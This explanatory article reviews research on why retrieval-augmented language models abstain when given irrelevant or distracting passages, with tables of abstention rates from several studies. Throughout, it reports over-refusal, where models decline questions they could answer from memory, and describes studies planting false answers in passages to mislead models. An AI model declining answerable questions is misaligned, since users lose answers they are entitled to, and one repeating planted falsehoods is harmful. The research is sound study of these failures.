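# Why useless retrieved passages make language models decline to answer

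## What happens when the retrieved passage does not help

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions that combines a language model with a search tool. The tool searches a collection of documents for passages that resemble the question, and the software adds those passages to the model's prompt, the text to which the model responds. Developers use RAG to give a model recent or private information that its training did not include. The passages do not always help, and a model that answers a question correctly on its own may decline to answer it when the prompt includes a useless passage. Declining to answer for lack of knowledge or evidence is called abstention. It is odd that a useless passage causes abstention, since the passage does not erase anything the model learned in training.

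Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, illustrate the kinds of passage with a single question: who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967? The answer is Jimi Hendrix. A model can receive the question alone or with any of these passages:

- A relevant passage contains the correct answer or supports it. Here it is a text on guitar showmanship, which describes Hendrix burning his guitar at Monterey, apparently to upstage the destruction in The Who's set.
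- A distracting passage resembles the question but does not support the answer, and may mislead. This one seems to come from the notes to a music programme. It mentions Monterey Pop, 1967 and even burning things, but it names no guitarist.
- A random passage is ordinary text on an unrelated subject, usually one that the search tool found for a different question. This one concerns Warren Beatty and the casting of the 1961 film *Splendour in the Grass*.

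Distracting and random passages both count as uninformative context, and so does meaningless text, such as a string of arbitrary words.

If the model can name Hendrix unaided, it should answer "Jimi Hendrix" whichever passage it gets, or if it gets none. The relevant passage just adds a source. If the model can't name Hendrix unaided, it needs the relevant passage to answer, and it should say "I don't know" when it gets either of the other passages or none.

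In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) used much the same scheme to build training data. They sorted questions into four groups by whether the model answered correctly often enough in repeated attempts without passages, and whether the retrieved passages contained or directly implied the answer. For each group, they marked one reply as better and others as worse.

| Model knows the answer | Passages contain it | Better reply | Worse replies |
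|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | The correct answer | Wrong answers given with the useless passages; "I don't know" |
| No | Yes | The correct answer | Wrong answers given with or without the passages; "I don't know" |
| No | No | "I don't know" | Wrong answers given with or without the passages; the correct answer |

A model that knows about Hendrix and receives the Beatty passage belongs in the second row, where "I don't know" is a mistake. In the last row, where the model has neither knowledge nor evidence, even a correct answer counts as worse than "I don't know". Sun and colleagues reason that such an answer is speculation, and that rewarding it may encourage more speculation.

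"Jimi Hendrix" on its own is still not quite the best reply to someone who sees the Beatty passage, because it hides that the search failed. Yeh and Li want a model to signal the missing evidence and still answer when it knows enough. In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) had already trained models to give two answers, one from the passage and one from the model's own training. For the guitar question, that might be "the passage does not cover this, but it was Jimi Hendrix".

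### How the passage gets into the prompt

A primer by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how retrieval works. Before anyone asks a question, the developer splits the documents into chunks of at most a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes its meaning, so chunks on similar subjects get similar vectors. A database stores the vectors. When a question arrives, the system finds the chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's and adds those chunks to the prompt.

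The finished prompt is plain text. The one in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) consists of an instruction, the passages, the question and a cue for the answer. The instruction includes the sentence "Use only the information given in the contexts to answer the question." A model that followed this literally could not name Hendrix if given only the Beatty passage, even if it knew the answer. Other instructions let the model fall back on what it learned in training.

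Nothing in this procedure checks whether a passage answers the question. The search ranks chunks by how closely they resemble the question, so some chunk always ranks first. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, point out that today's tools return their best-ranked passages even when the collection holds no answer, so that "a miss looks exactly like a hit". Many systems use further models to reorder the first results, but developers tune those models to get the order right, and a correctly ordered list can still contain no useful passages.

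A developer can set a minimum score and discard any passage that falls below it. According to OpenAI's documentation, its file-search tool returns up to 20 chunks by default, with a minimum score of 0, which lets weak matches through. Raising the threshold may exclude some useful chunks, according to OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide. It also does little to remove distracting passages. The programme notes about Monterey Pop would probably score well because they resemble the question, which is what the score measures.

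Passages like the one about Beatty, by contrast, appear mostly in experiments. A search of any large collection would find something closer to a question about a rock festival. But if a collection has nothing on the user's subject, the best match can be nearly as unrelated. Random passages also suit experiments because they are clearly useless, whereas two readers might disagree about whether a distracting passage offers a hint.

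### What happens inside the model

A language model consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Its parametric knowledge is what it can answer from these weights, without a passage. Neeman and colleagues contrast this with contextual knowledge, which comes from text in the prompt. They concede that "knowledge" may be an anthropomorphic word for a network that predicts tokens. In this literature, a model "knows" that Hendrix burnt the guitar if it gives his name when asked without a passage, usually reliably over several attempts.

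A base model has learned only to predict the next token of a text, so it treats a question as a document to continue. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has been trained further to follow instructions. In the typical sequence that Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) describe in *AbstentionBench*, developers train the model on example instructions and replies, then optimise it on people's preferences between replies and, more recently, reward it for answers that a program can verify. The example replies can include ones that decline to answer, so a model may learn a habit of abstaining that its base version lacked or showed only weakly.

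The model converts each token of the prompt into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates the vector at every position, partly by drawing on the vectors at earlier positions, so information from the passage can reach the question that follows it. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state, and its numbers are called activations.

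The model computes the first token of its reply from the final-layer hidden state at the last prompt token, where it can draw on the whole prompt. It uses this vector to score every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. These probabilities determine how likely the reply is to begin with "Jimi" or with "The", as in "The passage does not mention this". The first token does not settle the whole reply, because a sentence that starts by noting the missing evidence can still end with Hendrix.

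In a chat model, this last token is usually a marker or line break that opens the model's turn. It is the same whether the prompt contains the Hendrix passage, the Beatty passage or no passage, so any difference in its hidden state must come from the text before it. Researchers can therefore ask the same question with and without a passage and measure the distance between the two hidden states, which is called the representation shift. The size of the shift does not show what changed, and some of it may result only from the prompt being longer.

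### Abstention, safety refusal and over-refusal

A model can also give a safety refusal, declining because answering could do harm. The wording may be almost the same as that of an abstention, but the reasons differ. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built matched questions to separate the two. One template asks how to find somebody's phone number. If the person is fictional, there is no number to know, but if the person is real and the number is private, the model should withhold it. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in their title and sort refusals of both kinds into 16 categories.

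Retrieved text can trigger either kind. In one example from Maskey and colleagues, a harmless question about the clinical steps for evaluating chest pain comes with two sound medical passages and a third that contains a fake medical certificate for euthanasia. A model that declines there may be reacting to dangerous material. The Beatty passage contains nothing dangerous, so a model that declines to name Hendrix when given that passage is abstaining.

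Whether an abstention is justified depends on what the model could have done. If it cannot name Hendrix, abstaining beside the Beatty passage is correct. If it can, the abstention is an over-refusal. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, turn this into a pair of rates. They put each question to a model repeatedly and class it as "should answer" or "should refuse" according to how well the model does. The over-refusal rate is then

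over-refusal rate = "should answer" questions on which the model abstains ÷ all "should answer" questions,

and the proper refusal rate is the same fraction for the "should refuse" questions. Both depend on where the experimenter draws the line, because a model may get a question right on some attempts and wrong on others. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some of their "should refuse" questions receive correct answers for this reason.

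Whether a model should abstain also depends on the system's purpose. A company may want an assistant that answers only from the company's own documents, so that staff can trace every statement to a page. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a benchmark for such systems, gives its automated judge a context without the answer and has it check only whether the model refused. A model that answered "Jimi Hendrix" from memory would fail, even though the answer is true. By the standard of Zhou and colleagues, the same model would have done well, and abstaining would have been the error. Neither standard is wrong, but an abstention rate means little without knowing which one applies and what the prompt's instructions were.

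Inconsistent terms make this harder. Zhou and colleagues use "refusal" to mean abstention. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, use it for declining to answer from flawed context, and much of the safety literature uses it for refusing on safety grounds. "Over-refusal" is also ambiguous. Maskey and colleagues use it for a model's refusal of a harmless question, regardless of what the model knows, typically because there is harmful text among the passages. "Abstention" is not always clearer. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines it as "the refusal to answer a query" and includes refusals over harm, while Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish it from refusals on grounds of policy, safety or copyright.

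Replies that combine a disclaimer with an answer are also hard to classify. Wen and colleagues class a reply as partial abstention if it declines to answer and then answers anyway, and Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply that expresses uncertainty or caveats as an abstention. Under a broad reading of these definitions, "the passage does not cover this, but it was Jimi Hendrix" could count as an abstention, although it is close to the ideal reply.

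### Three explanations

Suppose a model names Hendrix when asked without a passage, but when the Beatty passage is in its prompt, it replies that the text does not contain the answer. There are three main explanations for this change.

The model may decline to answer because it detects internally that the passage is useless. Yeh and Li favour this explanation, writing that models "internally recognize uninformative context" and move into a refusal mode.

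The model may have been trained, or told in the prompt, to answer only from the supplied text. It then declines whenever that text lacks the answer, even if it learned the answer during training.

The remaining possibility is that unfamiliar input pushes the model's activations out of their usual range, and the model happens to abstain as a result. If so, the passage's uselessness does not cause the abstention.

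The training data for *DisentQA* show how a model could be taught to abstain. In 85,540 training examples, Neeman and colleagues took questions with known answers and replaced the proper passage with a randomly chosen one. In one example, the question is which country borders both Belarus and Romania, the passage is about an ancient Indian epic, and the target for the passage-based answer is "unanswerable". Some versions of the model also had to give "Ukraine" from parametric knowledge, but for versions that gave a single answer, the correct response was just "unanswerable". A model trained that way would abstain when given the Beatty passage because it had been trained to do so when the passage didn't help.

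Unfamiliarity is easy to confuse with uselessness. An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike anything in the model's training data. The Beatty passage is ordinary English about a well-known actor, and if anything about the prompt is unusual, it is the pairing of that passage with a question about a guitar. The programme notes on Monterey Pop are just as useless but not at all unusual. A badly scanned page that names Hendrix might be very unusual and still supply the answer.

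These explanations can all be true at once. A model that has learned to abstain whenever the text lacks the answer must somehow tell when the answer is missing, so the learned habit may rely on the same signal that the first account describes. The model might tell this partly from an unusual pairing of passage and question. Evidence for one account is therefore not automatically evidence against another, and the useful experiments are those in which the accounts predict different results.

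If a taught habit is responsible, the same passage should cause fewer abstentions in a base model, or under a prompt that allows answers from memory. If unfamiliarity is responsible, a strange but useful passage should affect the model about as much as a strange and useless one. The claim about an internal signal is harder to test. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from hidden states, can show that the model contains information about the passage's usefulness, but the model may not use that information when it replies. To test whether it does, researchers use activation steering, in which they add a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model runs and check whether its behaviour changes. If the signal causes the abstention, cancelling it should make the model answer "Jimi Hendrix" again with the Beatty passage still in the prompt.

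## Answers and abstentions under different kinds of useless text

The most direct way to compare these explanations is to keep the question fixed, change the text that comes with it, and count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Accuracy alone is not enough, because it falls by the same amount whether a model gives a wrong answer or replies "the passage doesn't mention this."

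### Removing the passage or replacing it

In *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*, Wen, Howe and Wang (2024) made a comparison similar to the one between the Beatty passage and no passage. They tested six models on four sets of questions. The largest set, SQuAD2, has 11,873 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, about half of which can be answered from the paragraph. They asked each question in four versions: with its own paragraph, with no paragraph, with a paragraph from another question, and with its own paragraph followed by a random one. The prompts asked for an answer but allowed the model to abstain. One prompt reads, "Answer 'Unanswerable' when you are not sure about the answer."

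For the questions that their own paragraph answers, these are the percentages on which each model abstained:

| Model | Own paragraph | No paragraph | Random paragraph | Own paragraph plus a random one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 44.7 | 59.5 | 99.5 | 67.5 |
| Vicuna 1.5 13B | 21.1 | 49.4 | 94.9 | 29.3 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 4.4 | 95.6 | 99.8 | 3.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8 | 13.3 | 84.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.7 | 40.8 | 99.2 | 5.2 |
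| GPT-4o | 5.1 | 40.0 | 100.0 | 5.1 |

GPT-4o attempted 60% of these questions from memory when given no paragraph, and none when given a random one. Adding the random paragraph raised Mistral 7B's abstentions from about one question in eight to five in six.

Some of the lost attempts would have been wrong anyway, so the table does not give the rate of over-refusal, but the published averages allow a rough estimate. SQuAD2's scoring measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, and it gives full marks for "unanswerable" on the unanswerable half. Without those marks, GPT-4o scored about 26 points out of 100 on the answerable questions when it had no paragraph, and almost none when it had a random one. So for roughly a quarter of those questions, GPT-4o could produce the answer unaided but abstained when given an irrelevant paragraph. Wen and colleagues count this as better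 abstention because they wanted models to abstain when the proper text was missing, but much of it is over-refusal by the standard of Zhou and colleagues.

The same swap had the opposite effect on BioASQ, a set of 140 yes-or-no questions written by biomedical experts. Without a passage, GPT-4o answered 48.6% correctly and 5.7% wrongly, and abstained on the remaining 45.7%. With a random passage, it answered 33.6% correctly and 66.4% wrongly. None of the six models abstained on any BioASQ question when given a random passage. Wen and colleagues examined GPT-3.5 more closely and found that random passages strongly biased it towards answering "no".

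The prompt is probably part of the reason, since it told models to answer only "yes" or "no" to such questions. When the researchers removed that instruction in a separate test, Llama 2 and Flan-T5 abstained much more readily. The instruction can't be the whole reason, because GPT-4o abstained on every answerable question in PubmedQA, another set of biomedical yes-or-no questions, when given a random passage. Wen and colleagues don't explain the difference. The difference does show that a useless passage can turn an abstention into a wrong answer, as well as a wrong answer into an abstention.

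The fourth question set, QASPER, contains 1,451 questions about particular computer science papers, many of which make no sense without the paper ("Do they separately evaluate performance of their learned representations"). GPT-4o abstained on 97.5% of the answerable questions with no passage and on 94.3% with a random one. The study's text reports that random passages raised abstention well above the no-passage level on this set too, but its table shows the reverse for five of the six models. The models could hardly answer these questions from memory, so there were few answers for a random passage to suppress.

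### Passages that resemble the question

Real search tools mostly return distracting passages, whose effect can be compared with that of random ones using the unanswerable half of SQuAD2. Its question writers altered these questions so that each paragraph is still on the subject but no longer contains the answer. One question asks who moved to Hollywood in 2004, while its paragraph mentions a move that year to Holyrood, in Edinburgh. All six models abstained less often with these paragraphs than with random ones. GPT-3.5 abstained on 53.3% of the unanswerable questions when given the related paragraphs and on 99.2% of the same questions when given random ones. The rate rose from 24.9% to 84.2% for Mistral 7B and from 83.5% to 99.8% for GPT-4o.

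Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, turned this into a measurement for single passages. They told a model to answer a question from one passage and to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain the answer. For a passage p that does not help with a question q, they defined

distracting effect of p for q = 1 − probability that the model outputs "NO-RESPONSE" given q and p.

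A passage scores near 0 if the model almost certainly abstains and near 1 if it almost certainly answers. The researchers can read the probability from the model after it processes the prompt, without generating any text. They applied the measure to 4,700 questions and seven instruction-tuned models with between 3 billion and 70 billion weights.

One question was which film has the song "On the Road Again" (the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*). A passage about other Willie Nelson songs in films had a distracting effect of 0.02 on Llama 3.2 3B. Another passage had an effect of 0.97 on the same model, even though it described the idea that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception. Its effect on Llama 3.3 70B was only 0.04. Such large differences between models were unusual, and the same passages generally distracted all seven. Most scores were near one end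 of the scale or the other. For Llama 3.1 8B, 72% were either below 0.2 or above 0.8.

Useless passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those lower down. Reordering the results with a second model made the top useless passages even more distracting. Amiraz and colleagues reason that the features that make a search tool rank a useless passage highly also tend to mislead the language model. A better search tool may therefore cause fewer abstentions and more wrong answers when the collection does not contain the answer.

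Wrong answers are most common when a passage supports a false answer. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) compared missing evidence with false evidence on three small models (Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B). The test began with 1,000 questions, each with five passages. In the "missing" version, all five were highly ranked search results that lacked the answer. In the "misleading" version, Setiawan took a relevant passage, replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one (the singer Tami Lynn became Anne Archer) and placed it among four passages without the answer. The replacement worked for 532 of the questions.

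The prompt told the models to use only the supplied text, and one version also told them to abstain if the text did not contain enough information. Under that version, they answered at most 1% of questions when the evidence was missing and 41.6% on average when one passage was false. In 63% of those answers, they repeated the planted name. Setiawan concludes that the models check whether the text offers an answer, but not whether the answer is true.

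The near-total abstention on missing evidence is somewhat at odds with the findings of Amiraz and colleagues, who also tested Llama 3.1 8B and found highly ranked search results among the most distracting passages. The format of the replies may explain some of the difference. Setiawan required the model to fill in a field with either "answer" or "abstain" in every reply, so abstaining was always an explicit option.

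Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, sorted passages by a different criterion. They call a context sufficient if someone could construct a plausible answer from it, whether or not that answer is correct. For 115 deliberately difficult questions, people judged the context sufficient in 54.8% of cases. The insufficient contexts often mentioned the person or thing in the question, so they were distracting passages rather than random ones. The models received a prompt that had them reason step by step, and gave these replies:

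| Model | Insufficient: correct (%) | Insufficient: wrong (%) | Insufficient: abstained (%) | Sufficient: abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 15.4 | 61.5 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6 | 36.5 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7 | 19.2 | 73.1 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6 | 34.6 | 55.8 | 3.2 |

The left-hand columns are based on 52 questions, so one reply changes a figure by nearly two percentage points. The sufficient and insufficient contexts also belong to different questions, so this comparison is weaker than Wen and colleagues'. Even so, GPT-4o clearly does not always abstain when the text fails to help. It abstained on only about three in five questions with insufficient context, compared with every answerable SQuAD2 question that came with a random paragraph.

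On two larger sets of 500 questions each, Joren and colleagues used an automated judge to label each context sufficient or insufficient. The models often answered correctly even when the context was insufficient, and GPT-4o did so about 60% of the time in both sets. The researchers attribute most of these correct answers to what the models already knew. But some insufficient contexts were still useful because they supplied one of several facts the model needed or cleared up an ambiguity in the question.

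### How recent models behave

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, tested 27 models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The models could search only a copy of the game's wiki from 31 March 2025. The researchers wrote 700 questions that this copy answers and 300 about things added to the game later. One of the 300 asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The old pages cover leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, so a search finds closely related text that doesn't answer the question. The models could answer from the passages or from memory.

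Thakur and colleagues also separated two replies that other studies might lump together. A model can acknowledge that it lacks the information, or it can declare that copper horse armour does not exist, which they call a premise denial. Only an acknowledgement counts as correct abstention. They ran 13 of the models both with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model writes out reasoning before its answer, and so had 40 configurations. The averages were:

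| | No search | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions: acknowledged the gap | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable questions: denied the premise | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Answerable questions: attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answerable questions: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

Related but insufficient text greatly increased abstention here, and abstaining was correct. Without a search, most models guessed or denied the premise. The old pages in the prompt gave them evidence that the answer was missing, such as a list of horse armours with no copper entry. Further searches undid part of the gain. GPT-OSS 120B abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search, but after more searches it found a passage on Magma Cubes and answered from that. Retrieving ten passages instead of five, which gives a model more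 text that resembles an answer, also lowered abstention from 56.8% to 51.7% across 11 models.

Joren and colleagues, by contrast, had found that retrieval lowered abstention, from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They suggest that any supplied text may make models more confident. But their figures cover all questions, including many that the passages did answer, and abstention should fall on those. Thakur and colleagues count abstentions only on questions that none of the supplied passages could answer. The starting points also differ between the studies. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without passages in Joren and colleagues' test, so its rate could not rise.

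Models in *DeclineCraft* varied widely in how often they acknowledged the gap on unanswerable questions. After one search, Gemma 4 31B acknowledged it on 83.3% of these questions and still attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash acknowledged it on about 70% of unanswerable questions, and Qwen3-Next 80B on 13%. The rate was not significantly associated with model size or release date. The 27 models are mostly open-weight or smaller commercial models, so the results may not carry over to the strongest systems.

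The answerable questions offer some evidence about over-refusal. For 9% of them, the search failed to return the passage from which the researchers had written the question, yet the models abstained on only 2.7% of all answerable questions. Even if every abstention followed a failed search, the models abstained after only about 30% of failed searches, far below GPT-4o's 100% abstention rate when given random paragraphs. However, another retrieved passage may sometimes have contained the same fact, and the attempted answers were not necessarily correct.

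In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed and colleagues found that models sometimes answered when they should have declined and sometimes declined when they should have answered. They began with questions that the leading models they tested had answered correctly from a passage. They then altered the question or the passage to create a defect, such as a missing fact, a contradiction or an ambiguity. For example, they changed "the East India Company" to "the company" in one question and added a sentence about the Dutch East India Company to the passage. Some of the alterations were mild enough that a model should still have answered. They tested more than 30 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and DeepSeek-R1, on 1,600 cases with one document and 1,506 with several.

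The prompt asked each model either to answer or to give a code for the type of defect. On the cases with several documents, even the leading models gave the right code less than half the time. Some models declined over 60% of the questions they should have answered, while others answered confidently despite a serious defect. Models that were larger or had more room to reason did no better. Abstaining with the wrong code counted as a failure, so accuracy understates how often models noticed a defect.

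### Why some studies find too much abstention and others too little

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from differences in how closely the passage relates to the question. Models abstained close to 100% of the time on SQuAD2 when given random paragraphs, but answered some questions when given related ones. They abstained much less often when the passage supported a false answer. Researchers who test with random text tend to find too much abstention, while those who test with highly ranked search results tend to find too little.

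The prompt also matters, because a model with no obvious way to abstain will usually answer. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) gave Llama 2 13B a few worked examples, each ending in an answer, and then a question with a random passage. Accuracy fell sharply on all five question sets. The model copied some wrong answers from the passage and made up others, whereas the models of Wen and colleagues would have responded to such a passage with "unanswerable".

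A prompt can make models abstain more often. When Thakur and colleagues replaced their own prompt with the one from *RefusalBench*, which restricts answers to the supplied text, models declined many of the answerable *Minecraft* questions.

An older finding shows how much prompts and scoring can distort results. Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues reported in *The Power of Noise* (2024) that adding random documents to retrieved ones almost always improved accuracy. With four retrieved documents, accuracy rose by up to 7 percentage points, a relative gain of 35%, which implies a rise from about 20% to 27%. The result attracted attention because it suggested that developers might benefit from adding irrelevant text on purpose.

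*The Powerless Noise* (2026) reproduced the 2024 result, then repeated the experiment with newer models, clearer prompts and looser output limits. Accuracy rose substantially in every condition, and the apparent benefit of random documents shrank. The paper attributes the effect to the combination of prompt, output limits and scoring. The 2024 result is therefore poor evidence that random text helps current models. It also gives no information about abstention, because its accuracy scores did not separate abstentions from errors.

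A model can over-refuse only questions it could have answered without passages. Setiawan's models answered 12% of the 532 questions correctly without passages, so most of their abstentions when evidence was missing were justified. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception on the questions drawn from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. It answered 32.7% of them correctly on its own, but none when it was given five passages without the answer and allowed to abstain, so it over-refused about a third of them. It may have been following the instruction to use only the supplied text.

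In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 1,500 questions with ordinary search results from Wikipedia. Each model did at least as well with the passages as without them in more than 80% of comparisons. This rate was sometimes lower for larger models than for smaller ones. The researchers explain that larger models answer more questions correctly on their own, so retrieval can cause them to lose more correct answers. The study measured only correctness, so in those cases the models may have answered wrongly or abstained. The results suggest that retrieval harms a minority of replies in ordinary use, while the experiments with random passages show something closer to the worst case.

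The last source of disagreement is scoring. Suppose a model receives the Beatty passage and replies "Jimi Hendrix" from memory. The studies would treat this reply quite differently:

| Study | How it would count "Jimi Hendrix" |
|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | A correct answer that lowers the abstention rate |
| Joren and colleagues | A correct answer |
| Amiraz and colleagues | A sign that the passage distracts |
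| Setiawan | A failure to abstain |
| Muhamed and colleagues | A missed refusal |
| Thakur and colleagues | A correct answer |

Amiraz and colleagues recognise the problem and use their scores only to rank passages for the same question, reasoning that answers from memory should raise all of those scores by a similar amount. The scores are sound for ranking, but they can't be used to measure how often a model over-refuses.

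Average scores can also hide abstention completely. When Wen and colleagues replaced the proper paragraphs in SQuAD2 with random ones, Mistral 7B started to abstain on nearly every question. By the same subtraction as before, its score on the answerable questions fell from about 52 to about 2. Its overall score still rose from 38.5 to 43.1, because abstaining earned it full marks on most of the unanswerable half.

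### Whether the text is useless or merely unfamiliar

None of these experiments isolates unfamiliarity, so they don't test whether unfamiliar input causes abstention. The random passages, like the Beatty passage, are ordinary text paired with the wrong question. None of the studies reports abstention rates for random tokens, blank padding or meaningless filler of the same length as a passage.

*The Power of Noise* comes closest to such a test. Besides random Wikipedia documents, it tried text from Reddit and nonsensical sentences made of random words, which are about as unlike normal input as text can be. But it added this material to retrieved documents, some of which could contain the answer, and it reported accuracy. Its results therefore can't show whether nonsense alone would make a model abstain on a question it could answer from memory.

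Some other results limit how much unfamiliarity could explain. When Wen and colleagues added a random paragraph after the proper one, GPT-4o abstained on 5.1% of the answerable questions, the same rate as with the proper paragraph alone. The rates for Flan-T5, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 barely changed. The added paragraph was the same kind of mismatched text that had raised GPT-4o's abstention rate to 100%. So while the answer was available, neither the extra length nor the mismatched text was enough to make these four models abstain much more often. Llama 2 and Vicuna abstained more, by 23 and 8 percentage points, and some general disturbance remains possible for them.

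Models don't need unfamiliar text to abstain, either. Setiawan's models abstained on at least 99% of questions when all five passages were fluent, closely related search results that lacked the answer. Those prompts were ordinary except for the missing answer, as were the *Minecraft* pages about horse armour.

Both findings fit a model that responds to the absence of an answer, but they don't rule out that unfamiliarity also contributes. Random paragraphs caused more abstention than related ones on the same SQuAD2 questions. This could be because a random paragraph is more obviously useless, because it is a more unusual match for the question, or both. The two properties have varied together in every comparison so far.

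An experiment could separate the two explanations by using questions that a model reliably answers without added text, under a prompt that allows answers from memory. The guitar question, for example, could be paired with five texts of equal length: the Hendrix passage, the same passage with scrambled spelling that leaves his name legible, the Beatty passage, a string of random words, and blank padding. If unfamiliar text causes abstention, the model should abstain more often with the scrambled Hendrix passage than with the clean one, and more often with the random words than with the Beatty passage. If the missing answer causes it, the model should name Hendrix with either version of the Hendrix passage and abstain about as often with the Beatty passage as with the random words. The padding would show how much of any change comes from length alone.

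## Hidden states with and without a passage

A random passage can make a model abstain from a question it would otherwise answer correctly. Reply counts don't show what the passage changed inside the model, so Yeh and Li asked models the same questions with and without passages and compared the hidden states at the last prompt token. Random passages shifted these states a long way, and models were more likely to abstain when the shift was larger. Yeh and Li infer that the models recognise useless context. The shift is well documented, but it alone doesn't establish this, because some such shift would come before almost any abstention, whatever its cause.

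### How Yeh and Li set up the comparison

Reading hidden states requires a model's weights, so Yeh and Li chose three instruction-tuned models that anyone can download: Gemma 3 27B from Google, Llama 4 Scout from Meta and Qwen3-Next 80B from Alibaba. They also tested the base versions of Gemma and Llama, but Alibaba had not released a base version of Qwen3-Next.

They drew 200 questions at random from each of four sets. TriviaQA comes from quiz websites and Natural Questions from Google searches. PopQA has questions about obscure people and things, based on facts from the database Wikidata. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

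Each model first answered every question without a passage, and Qwen3-Next judged the answers. A question counted as easy for a model if the model answered it correctly, and hard otherwise. Gemma had 150 easy questions in TriviaQA but only 66 in PopQA. Abstaining on an easy question is roughly what Zhou and colleagues call over-refusal, though the line between easy and hard is blurred. Guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, so some of Gemma's 155 easy StrategyQA questions were probably lucky guesses. Base Gemma also answered 15.6% of the hard TriviaQA questions correctly when given a random passage, which is very unlikely to have helped.

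The passages came from MassiveDS, a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens divided into chunks of 256 words. For each question, a search model returned 20 chunks, and GPT-5 labelled each one relevant, distracting or neutral. Yeh and Li discarded the neutral ones. Their random passages were chunks retrieved for a different question in the same set. This was a good choice because the random passages were similar to the others in length, source and style, and differed mainly in which question they were retrieved for.

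Yeh and Li checked samples of 50 by hand. They disagreed with one of Qwen3-Next's verdicts on the replies and with none of GPT-5's "relevant" labels. They also found that fewer than 5% of the distracting passages gave an indirect hint.

In the main test, each prompt contained one passage or none. Some published rates are as low as 0.7% for a group of 50 questions, so the model must have replied to each question more than once, presumably with different passages.

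### What the models replied

These are the replies to the easy TriviaQA questions, which the models had answered correctly without a passage:

| Model | Passage | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, base | Relevant | 92.4 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| | Distracting | 79.5 | 15.8 | 4.7 |
| | Random | 89.4 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 3, instruction-tuned | Relevant | 90.4 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
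| | Distracting | 8.5 | 29.7 | 61.8 |
| | Random | 1.7 | 0.7 | 97.6 |
| Llama 4, base | Relevant | 93.5 | 6.2 | 0.3 |
| | Distracting | 67.7 | 31.1 | 1.2 |
| | Random | 91.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 4, instruction-tuned | Relevant | 89.7 | 8.5 | 1.8 |
| | Distracting | 34.6 | 26.4 | 39.0 |
| | Random | 38.7 | 2.5 | 58.8 |

A random passage made almost no difference to the base models. With one, the instruction-tuned Gemma declined to answer nearly every question, and the tuned Llama declined more than half. Hardly any of the lost answers were replaced by wrong ones. Qwen3-Next answered 33.9% of its easy TriviaQA questions correctly with a random passage, so it lost about two-thirds of them.

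On all four question sets, the tuned models abstained at these rates when given a random passage:

| Question set | Gemma 3: easy (%) | Gemma 3: hard (%) | Llama 4: easy (%) | Llama 4: hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 97.6 | 98.1 | 58.8 | 79.2 |
| Natural Questions | 97.5 | 97.4 | 60.2 | 80.5 |
| PopQA | 94.7 | 92.6 | 98.8 | 99.1 |
| StrategyQA | 98.3 | 95.7 | 80.1 | 80.9 |

Gemma abstained about as often on questions it could answer as on questions it couldn't, so its knowledge had no visible effect on the decision. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, Llama abstained about 20 percentage points less often on questions it could answer than on those it couldn't. On PopQA it abstained almost every time, even on facts it had just recalled. Llama's knowledge of such obscure facts may be weaker, but Yeh and Li don't test this.

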